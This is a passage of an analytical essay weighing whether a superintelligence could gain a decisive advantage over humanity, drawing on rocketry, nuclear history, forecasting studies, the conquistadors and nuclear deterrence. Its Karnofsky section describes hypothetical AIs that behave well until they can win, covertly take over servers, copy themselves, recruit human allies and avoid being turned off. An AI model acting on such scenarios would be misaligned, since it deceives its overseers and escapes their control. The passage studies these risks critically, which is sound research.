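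Defenders reply that a forecast can be testable without a plan. Someone can bet that a chess master will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves, and will lose the money if the beginner wins. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will eventually win and less sure of its next move. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand an AI's exact plan before believing that it could succeed.

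The reply is right about what a prediction needs, but chess gives the bettor two things that the takeover debate lacks. One is a record of results. Chess federations use players' past games to give them ratings, and if one player is rated d points above another, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The formula doesn't use information about moves, but the ratings come from many past games. No superintelligence has tried to take over a world, so nobody can calculate a rating for one.

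Chess also has known rules. *What is Vinge's principle?* contrasts it with geopolitics, where what we know of the mechanics does not set absolute limits on what an actor could achieve. Popper similarly thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, whose eclipses astronomers can predict. Chess is like this, since every game begins from the same position and nothing outside the board changes the rules. But a struggle for control of the world would happen only once, from an unprecedented starting position.

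The rules also limit what intelligence can achieve. Even a brilliant chess player cannot give checkmate with only a king, so a sensible person would check that a master still had enough pieces to win before betting on them. In the takeover debate, a sufficiently powerful technology corresponds to one of those pieces. The comparison with chess supports the claim that a superintelligence would find a winning move if one existed, but it assumes that one exists.

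Defenders could answer that the real world should favour the smarter side even more than chess does. Intelligence gives almost no advantage at noughts and crosses and a large one at chess, and the world offers far more options than a chessboard. An example on Arbital is an AI that cannot beat a human at noughts and crosses, but gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human in the face. This is a fair reason to expect surprises, but the weaker side also has more options in the real world, including some that no chess player has, such as pulling out a plug. We can only guess how much the advantage of intelligence grows as the number of options increases.

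As with chess, people can at least test whether an AI succeeds at a smaller real-world task without first describing how it would do so, provided that somebody can build the test environment and run the test safely. AISI built its Zero Energy network without deliberately leaving a way in, so its staff had no planned route to check for. They could still see whether an AI got through, and two models did. Those two successes are evidence about hacking one small network.

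### What the difficulty counts for

Suppose that a reader starts by giving the existence claim a 30% chance. If the claim is true, the reader thinks there is a 95% chance that people today would fail to describe the technology in detail, because of all the difficulties above. If the claim is false, failure is certain. After learning that nobody has managed it, the reader should revise the estimate to:

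(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The numbers are invented, but the belief would barely change from any starting point, because an observation has little effect on a belief if it was almost equally likely whether or not the belief is true. The absence of a full description would count heavily against the claim if anyone could have produced one fairly easily, but the difficulties above suggest that it would not have been easy. The difficulty of describing these technologies is therefore practically no evidence about whether any of them exists.

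A specific physical obstacle counts against a proposed technology whether or not anyone has produced a design for it. Engineers reject perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved. Jones's objections to Drexler's machinery also have some force because they concern friction, heat and stray molecules rather than the lack of a finished design.

Somebody in the tenth century could not have described either an air conditioner or a powder that turns lead into gold when heated with it. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the powder, but only the air conditioner turned out to be possible.

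## What can be established in advance all the same?

People can sometimes learn what a technology could do well before they learn how to make it, what it would cost or when it will arrive. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, could not build a spacecraft in 1903. But unlike the alchemists who tried to make gold, he knew the relevant physics, and he could calculate whether a rocket would ever be able to leave the Earth. Physicists later did something similar for the atomic bomb.

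### Calculating what physics allows

Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the most speed that a rocket can gain by burning its fuel:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance. If burning hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at 4.5 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much full as empty. Building such a rocket is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier. If gunpowder produces exhaust at one kilometre a second, the ratio is about 73,000, which is not feasible.

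Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses the example of Tsiolkovsky in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). He identified the right kind of rocket fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space. He also ruled out gunpowder, but this did not rule out every solid fuel, and much better ones later put satellites into orbit. A calculation that one design would work is enough to show that the goal is possible, but ruling out one design is little evidence against the others.

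Drexler calls this method exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* compares it to the early, conceptual stage of ordinary design, except that its purpose is to understand what future manufacturing could produce, not to develop a product. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler describing his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", in contrast to the time-bound consequences of human actions, so by his own account the method does not predict dates.

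The method relies on wide safety margins and on designs that are easy to analyse, even if they would be too inefficient to sell. Notes by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015) on a conversation with Drexler describe *Nanosystems* as a conservative argument of this kind, covering a limited range of materials and uses.

A margin protects the designer only against errors smaller than the margin. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems*, for example, were much too low where Jones could check them. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation left less room for such errors, because it follows from the conservation of momentum and anybody could test it with a small rocket. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, so Drexler's calculations have not settled that question as Tsiolkovsky's did for rockets.

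A calculation about a device can be correct before the device is built, as Tsiolkovsky's were for spacecraft, but some critics distrust all such calculations. Freitas once proposed an artificial red blood cell that would carry 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural one. The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, dismissed the figure as "a calculation of something that does not exist". The lack of a working device is a good reason not to expect one in hospitals soon, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

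His equation didn't show how to build pumps, keep an engine from melting or pay for the work. The first rocket to reach space was a German V-2, a weapon that burned alcohol. The writer Arthur C. Clarke was also partly right in 1945, when he proposed relaying signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. He got the orbits right about 19 years early, but he expected people to live on board. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked, and that a list including all the failures might look much worse.

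To get closer to a date, Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AIs would take to develop one precisely specified technology, given how many of them there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Epoch AI knows of only one public study like this, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that abundant robot labour could double within weeks. For nanotechnology, the time needed would depend heavily on how many rounds of experiments the AIs had to run, which nobody knows.

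### From radium to the bomb

The atomic bomb took 31 years to go from a guess in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* to a working weapon, and the quality of the predictions changed greatly over that time. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat coming from radium and found that it could melt more than its own weight of ice every hour. Radium gives off heat for centuries, so physicists could infer that it holds hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as the same weight of coal. The chemist Frederick Soddy explained this in a popular book, to which Wells dedicated his novel.

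Wells saw that everything depended on how quickly the energy came out. He had a scientist in the novel learn to trigger radioactivity artificially in 1933, a few months before Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie did so. But he was lucky with the date, and he got the mechanism wrong. His bombs keep exploding because they contain an invented element that releases half its energy in 17 days. In 1914 nobody could have calculated how large an atomic bomb had to be, or whether one was possible, so a general who took the novel seriously would have had reason to worry but would not have known what to build or look for.

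Szilard supplied a better mechanism in 1933. Physicists had discovered the neutron the year before, and because it has no electric charge, the nucleus of an atom does not repel it. Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike further atoms and release four, and so on. A kilogram of uranium-235, the material in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so roughly 81 doublings would be enough to split them all. At a hundred-millionth of a second per doubling, that would take less than a millionth of a second. (A real bomb blows itself apart before it finishes.)

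He also understood that there would be a critical mass, below which too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue. He patented his ideas and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and beryllium, one of his main candidates, does not work. By December 1938 he had given up hope and told the Admiralty that the patent was not worth keeping. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium.

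Experiments in 1939 showed that a splitting uranium atom releases two or three neutrons on average. A bomb still looked impractical because most physicists were thinking about natural uranium, which is less than 1% uranium-235. Most of the rest absorbs neutrons without splitting. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft.

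Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, asked in March 1940 what would happen with pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, and estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. Nobody had yet measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls had to guess, and the critical mass is very sensitive to that guess:

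M ∝ 1/σ³

Here σ measures how likely a neutron is to hit a nucleus and react. If the guess for σ is four times too high, the calculated mass is 64 times too low.

Their memorandum was nevertheless good enough to act on. An aircraft can carry a bomb whether it contains one kilogram of uranium or 50, so their conclusion held despite the error. Their statements about production were less reliable. The method they suggested for separating uranium-235 did not work with the gas they had in mind, and the American project used several others at enormous expense. A British committee that followed up the memorandum expected to have material for a bomb by the end of 1943, but the first test took place in July 1945.

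A usable estimate of the bomb's size therefore became possible only about five years before the weapon existed. It required an experimental discovery that Szilard could not have predicted, measurements of the neutrons, and someone who thought to ask about the pure material. The estimate was also kept secret from the public.

Drexler's replicators seem closer to Szilard's chain reaction in 1934 than to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940. They have a proposed mechanism, and experimenters have placed single molecules by machine, but nobody has the measurements needed to tell whether a complete replicator would work. Szilard turned out to be right, but in 1934 he had no way to know whether a suitable element existed.

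### A warning about something nobody has made

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror-image life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use the same forms of the main ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules to recognise an infection, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants would have poor defences against such a bacterium, and that little in nature would keep it in check. They thought nobody would be able to make one for at least ten years.

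The scientists could not test the danger of mirror bacteria directly without making one. They reasoned from how existing defences work, looked for anything that might reliably stop a mirror bacterium, and did not find enough to reassure them. This is a lower standard of proof than Drexler aims for in exploratory engineering, where he makes assumptions that count against his machines in order to show that they would work. When in doubt, the scientists assumed that the hazard was real, because releasing a self-copying organism could be irreversible. Their standard is sensible for deciding what not to build, but finding nothing known to prevent a disaster does not show that the disaster would happen.

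The warning affected policy long before anyone could have made the organism. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless strong evidence of safety emerged. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed where to draw the line between mirror organisms and individual mirror molecules, some of which might make useful drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating the organisms. These recommendations are not legally binding. They were also relatively easy to accept, because few laboratories were trying to make a whole mirror cell. A similar warning about a profitable technology would probably meet more resistance.

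Even if the scientists are entirely right, their warning concerns destruction rather than control.

### Defeat without superhuman inventions

Holden Karnofsky, who has directed grants for reducing the risks of AI, tried to avoid most of the uncertainty about inventions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

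The number of AIs comes from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Using an existing forecast, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI, around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run more than 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research to make themselves cheaper to run. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that their population could quickly reach billions.

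These AIs would need a place to work where people could not turn them off. Karnofsky imagines that they recruit human allies to rent property, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal jobs. From there they could build robots and military equipment, infiltrate other computers and perhaps develop biological weapons. AIs in ordinary use elsewhere would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

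Unlike the nanotechnology stories, this argument uses abilities that we know are possible because people have them, such as writing software, running companies, recruiting followers and designing weapons. It does not depend on any single invention, so showing that a particular machine would not work does not refute it. It also does not require a mind that humans cannot understand, which makes it easier to discuss what the AIs could and could not do.

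It needs other assumptions, however, and the largest is that hundreds of millions of AIs would coordinate well enough to behave something like a single actor. Cold Takes asks readers to suppose that people "for some weird reason" keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later posts. Karnofsky answers the objection that rival AIs would balance one another by saying that what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That is true only if the AIs are on the same side. If half of them helped people to fight the other half, their total number would be little help in predicting who would win.

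The AIs would also need an enormous amount of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, running all the copies at once would take about 30 million chips and more than 20 gigawatts of power. Future chips should need less. Still, people would have to build most of this hardware before the AIs could take control of it, and it would be hard to hide. Karnofsky expects people to build it because it would be profitable.

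He also considers a world in which people run only a few human-level AIs. One of them might break into some servers, copy itself and find human allies, who could rent the computers that people had left unused out of caution. This scenario requires less hardware at first, but more skill at hacking and hiding.

Karnofsky replaces doubtful assumptions about chemistry with assumptions about how AIs would behave and how much control people would give them. Researchers can at least study the new assumptions with existing systems.

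### How often long-range forecasts come true

Another way to judge what people can foresee is to check their past forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about land warfare around 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had tested and qualified a complete system, put one into service, even experimentally, or offered one for sale.

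The average score was 0.76, but it varied greatly by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as sensors, computer networks and cyberattacks | 38 | 0.87 |
| Physical, such as vehicles, guns and armour | 43 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 0.76 |

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright found a similar difference among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel of experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright suggested that steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Cyberattack capabilities may be easier to foresee for the same reason. The military study provides less direct evidence about biology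 and nanotechnology, because Kott and Perconti excluded biological weapons and their list contains no molecular machines.

The average of 0.76 probably overstates how well people can predict surprising weapons. Some of the predictions were easy, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Others nearly contradicted each other. One was for an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another was for no such guns on aircraft or vehicles, so one was likely to be right whatever happened. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "might be possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction.

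Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed such studies, including this one, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Most forecasters had not said how confident they were, and nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted at the time. A high score might therefore reflect either good judgement or easy questions.

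The result also depends on whether a forecast has to get the date right. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead to be successful. In that study, an event predicted for 20 years' time had to occur within six years of the predicted date. In the military study, a technology only had to arrive by about 2020, so an early arrival did not count against the forecast. Long-range forecasting, like exploratory engineering, seems better at identifying what will become possible than at predicting when.

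Science fiction writers have a mixed record too. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) examined nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". This review is more informative than a list of famous successes because it includes the predictions that failed.

### Will the first dangerous technology be a familiar one?

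Pimpale thinks that an early superintelligence will probably reach technologies people have already imagined before it reaches others, because the familiar ones are easier. The first dangerous inventions should therefore be things that people expected to develop anyway within 20 to 50 years. He adds that an actor who wants to dominate the world has good reason to use the first method that works, because waiting for a better one might let a rival catch up. If Pimpale is right, people can prepare for the most important dangers by studying a fairly short list of technologies.

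He offers Wells's atomic bombs as evidence, but they only partly support his claim. Wells identified the source of the energy decades early. But Rutherford, who knew far more about atoms, still dismissed its practical use in 1933, and the discovery that made a bomb possible surprised almost everyone. A list of future weapons written in 1930 might have included atomic bombs without giving anyone a reason to rank them above death rays, which newspapers also discussed.

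One success is also weak evidence of how often the rule works. The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) lists several military technologies that appeared first in fiction, but warns that it chose them with hindsight. Its first example is the submarine in Jules Verne's 1870 novel, but a Confederate submarine had already sunk a warship in 1864. Many imagined technologies are also never built. The US Army, for example, spent years on a suit of powered armour with functions like those in the film *Iron Man*, then cancelled it in 2019 because of technical problems.

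A proper test of the heuristic would start with the technologies that became important and count how many of them people had foreseen. The forecasting studies instead start with forecasts and check whether they came true. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions and 76 come true, but 400 important technologies appear in the same period, including those 76. The forecasters are right 76% of the time but miss 81% of the important technologies. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies their forecasters missed, which they call a serious limitation because an unforeseen weapon could be a catastrophic surprise.

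Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. People have long imagined interstellar travel, which remains extremely hard, and biologists overlooked CRISPR gene editing for decades. An AI might find some unfamiliar inventions easier than famous ones. Pimpale's argument is stronger for inventions that need factories and long development, because rivals and governments will often be working towards the same things.

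A known technology can still surprise people. Kott told the National Academies that surprise usually comes from when and how somebody uses a technology. For example, people might expect AI systems to become excellent hackers, but not expect them to do so next year or to attack a particular target. A list of technologies would not protect them against this kind of mistake.

Pimpale's rule seems useful for deciding what to study first, but not what is safe to ignore. His list of possible routes includes drones, biological weapons, industrial takeover, persuasion, cyberweapons and nanotechnology, and it ends with "Unknown Unknowns".

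## Is any technology likely to give one actor a decisive advantage?

A list of routes that ends in "Unknown Unknowns" doesn't settle whether any of them would be decisive. Ngo's existence claim is that at least one physically possible technology, perhaps one nobody has thought of, would let an actor take control of the world if that actor had it in working order and nobody else did. The claim sets no limit on how long the technology would take to build or how far behind everyone else might be.

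The fastest takeover stories require more than the existence of a decisive technology. A superintelligence must be able to build it within a few years of coming into existence, and it must work against rivals who are only months behind. Mature nanotechnology might defeat even a close rival but take decades of experiments to develop, while better drones might arrive soon but defeat only a rival that was far behind. If those were the only two candidates, a decisive technology would be possible, but the stories would still fail because neither candidate would meet both conditions.

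### When the lead is centuries long

It is almost trivially true that a long enough technological lead would give one actor a decisive advantage. Suppose the present-day United States, with all its industry, shared a planet with the rest of the world as it was in 1726. Nobody else would have electric power, radio or a reliable way to shoot down aircraft. The Americans might struggle to govern every village, but they could stop anyone else from building a modern industry, which is enough to meet Pimpale's test.

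That example gives a very large actor a whole civilisation's technology, but a single person with modern knowledge would be much weaker. In the published comments on his report, Ngo doubted that one modern human could take over the Stone Age world, because that person would have to build everything from scratch, including ships. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought more recent periods would be easier, since they had more for a newcomer to take over. He guessed that the best-chosen person alive today would have about a 10% chance of conquering the world of the 1800s. Another commenter, Max Daniel, put the chance lower, because other people would eventually unite against the conqueror and a world empire would be very hard to hold. He found conquest more plausible for a well-coordinated group of up to a thousand people. A new superintelligence would be more like the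 lone time traveller than the transplanted country, since it would have knowledge but few factories.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a claim this permissive is useless for deciding what to do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may propose any capability that physics allows, there is always another dire threat and never a defence. This is a fair objection to using the claim to guide policy, but the claim could still be true.

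### How far technology could still go

The example of 1726 supports the claim about our future only if technology can still improve a great deal. Physical limits seem to be far off. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and one part in 20 trillion of what the Sun gives off. Computing is also far from its limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, so even if every operation erased 10,000 bits, it would use more than 20,000 times the minimum.

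An actor whose technology came much closer to the physical limits than anyone else's would probably be very powerful. But a large gap between present machines and those limits doesn't always matter in a conflict. Splitting uranium releases less than 0.1% of the energy contained in its mass, so much more powerful bombs may be possible, but a bigger bomb would be little help to an attacker who cannot find the enemy's submarines. The defender can also move closer to the limits if it has time. The argument from physical limits therefore supports fairly well the claim that some technology could give an actor with a long lead a decisive advantage, but it gives almost no information about what a superintelligence could build in its first few years.

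### Three conquests

Defenders of the claim often cite history as evidence about smaller leads. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three European conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized a string of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their armour, guns and ships were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did.

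Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, concludes that a small force can occasionally take a large part of the world with only modestly better technology, strategy and diplomacy. Better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda might therefore be enough for an AI, without swarms of nanobots.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquests, though. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suspects that experience also helped the Europeans, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for decades. In comments that Ngo published, Kokotajlo attributed the conquests 50% to technology, 30% to experience and organisation, 10% to luck and 10% to disease. These figures are one reader's impression,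 but they put half of the explanation outside technology, so the conquests are better evidence of what capable actors can do than of how decisive an invention can be.

Critics thought Kokotajlo had greatly underrated disease. He added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he knew much more about the subject but hadn't changed his overall opinion. His best reply is that no plague helped Afonso, and that Europeans also colonised India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Africa, where disease either played no part or hurt the Europeans more.

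Those comparisons are weaker than they look. Afonso took ports but did not topple the empires inland. Europeans conquered most of the African interior only in the late nineteenth century, when steamships, machine guns and quinine against malaria gave them more than a modest technological advantage. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's death set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

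The conquerors depended heavily on local people. When Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 native allies. Kokotajlo sees this as a warning about AI. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, rather than people fighting robots, and the advisers then turning out to be in charge. He also notes that the Spanish took over existing power structures, for instance ruling through a captive emperor, and that the Maya, who had many small states and no emperor, held out for much longer. Today there are nearly 200 states and no single ruler whose capture would give an intruder control of them all, but they share communications networks and chip suppliers, which might be almost as useful to an intruder.

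Even the most successful of these conquerors came nowhere near ruling the world. Several European countries had the same guns and ships, and they spent the following centuries fighting one another. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ...", but Spain never had sole possession of its guns and ships.

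Kokotajlo also proposed an experiment in which a champion of the board game Diplomacy would play anonymously against six amateurs. If the champion won 80% of the games, he thought this would be some evidence that a large advantage in skill makes it easy to take over the world. Ngo replied that the result would be a lot of evidence about Diplomacy but almost none about the world, because the game allows so few kinds of move. He seems right, particularly since all players start with similar pieces and can't invent new ones.

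### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and many have been grey (also did some harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far mainly by luck, and people cannot un-invent a technology.

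Nick Bostrom's "black balls" are technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, so his urn metaphor doesn't directly support a claim about one actor gaining control. One of his cases comes close, though. He imagines a world in which whichever power strikes first can safely destroy its enemy's forces, so even governments that would prefer peace have a strong reason to attack.

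The urn also suggests a way of thinking about the record so far. Suppose that people have made n important inventions, that none gave a single owner control of the world, and that before the first draw every possible proportion of decisive inventions seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one decisive invention among the next m is then:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

If n is 1,000 and AI helps produce 100 more, the chance is about 9%. If AI helps produce another 1,000, it is about 50%. A clean record is therefore not very reassuring when there are as many new draws as old ones.

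The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which nobody has a good reason to accept. It also assumes that future inventions are as likely to be decisive as past ones. Later inventions might be more dangerous because they are more powerful, or less likely to be decisive because the world they enter is harder to dominate. The formula is mainly useful for answering someone who thinks that thousands of years without a world conqueror settle the question.

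### Twenty candidates

A reader may think that each proposed technology will probably fail and still expect one of them to work. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each with a 10% chance of being decisive. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If they are fully correlated, so that either all of them work or none does, the chance is still only 10%. Most of the disagreement is about where the chance falls between 10% and 88%.

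One way to picture the middle is to suppose that every candidate depends on the same condition, for example that somebody can get past nuclear retaliation. If the condition fails, all 20 fail with it. If it holds, they succeed or fail independently. Each row below keeps every candidate's overall chance at 10%:

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that each candidate works if it does | Chance that at least one works |
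|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The candidate technologies probably share several conditions for success. Most have to overcome nuclear weapons, many need a large industrial base, and any that an AI develops in secret must go undetected. Adding more candidates does little to raise the chance that one will work if they would fail for the same reasons as the others.

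The 10% is also a guess. With 20 independent candidates at 1% each, the chance that at least one works is only 18%. But the calculation can underestimate the chance of a decisive advantage, because it treats each technology separately. A detector that finds most submarines and a shield that stops most missiles might be decisive against a nuclear power when combined, even if neither would be useful alone.

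### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the best historical evidence against the idea that the sole owner of a new weapon can quickly dominate its rivals. The monopoly did not stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing in February 1948, or Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

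The United States had few atomic bombs, about 13 in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting.

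Defenders of the existence claim can answer that the Americans never tried, and that their four-year monopoly was too short. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, some of them hydrogen bombs, and the aircraft to deliver them. If the Soviet Union had still had none, an American government willing to kill on that scale could probably have forced it to disarm. On this reading, the atomic bomb might have been decisive with a ten-year lead.

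In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) concludes from such cases that a rival doesn't have to match everything the leader can do. It only has to be able to block the leader, which usually takes less time than achieving dominance. The Soviet Union, for instance, could deter an attack with far fewer bombs than the Americans had. Wu's conclusion is sound where the rival can see the threat coming and has somewhere to work, as Soviet physicists did. It would not apply to a weapon that somebody could use everywhere on the day it was ready.

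### Almost every warhead

Anyone trying to rule the world today would face nine nuclear-armed states, several of which have a second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate after absorbing an attack. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of its enemies but whose nuclear weapons make it very difficult to invade. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win such a crisis because it cares more about the outcome. An AI that made one country ten times richer would not by itself change how these crises work.

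The policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could undermine a second strike by destroying all of the enemy's weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire (discussed above under hacking), or shooting down whatever the enemy launches. Any of the three would have to succeed almost completely, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

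Suppose an attacker destroys 98% of a rival's 500 warheads, leaving ten, and the attacker's missile defence stops each of those ten with probability m. The chance of stopping all ten is m¹⁰. A defence that stops 90% of warheads therefore gives the attacker only a 35% chance of escaping unharmed. For a 95% chance, the defence would have to stop 99.5% of them. Nobody could test the whole plan beforehand.

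Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are enormous and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater without noticing each other. An AI might combine faint clues from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but Winter-Levy expects defenders to respond, for example with decoys that play recordings of submarines. He cites an estimate by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But Winter-Levy doesn't rule out that submarines could become vulnerable for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

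Fearon adds that even a superintelligence could not predict some things. A general who chooses a plan by flipping a coin in private cannot reveal the choice beforehand, because he doesn't know it. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or hide its submarines in a large lake. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence. Highly effective mind control is the only capability Fearon can imagine that would clearly defeat all these tactics.

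Lalwani's conclusion that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence is a little stronger than his argument, which is that an attacker is unlikely ever to be confident of success. That doubt may be enough to restrain a president. Lalwani asks whether a president would really believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was. But an AI acting for itself would not have to persuade a president, and it might accept odds that no government would.

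Retaliation also requires a target. A country under attack can threaten the attacker's cities, but an AI attacker might have copies in data centres all over the world, including in that country. The AI would still be vulnerable, because the country could bomb some of the data centres and the AI would need electricity and chips. But the threat of retaliation that has restrained governments since the 1950s was designed for opponents with populations. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs as independent actors, so his argument applies mainly to states.

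### Could a cheaper arsenal defeat deterrence?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most developed answer to Fearon. Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is extremely difficult. The attacker has to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept these things out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost tenfold by the mid-2030s.

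He imagines an attacker building several huge systems at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines and for launchers on land. Other satellites would use lasers to search the sea to a depth of about 200 metres, and underwater drones would follow any submarines they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit. Very accurate missiles could carry warheads so small that the attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a government more willing to launch it.

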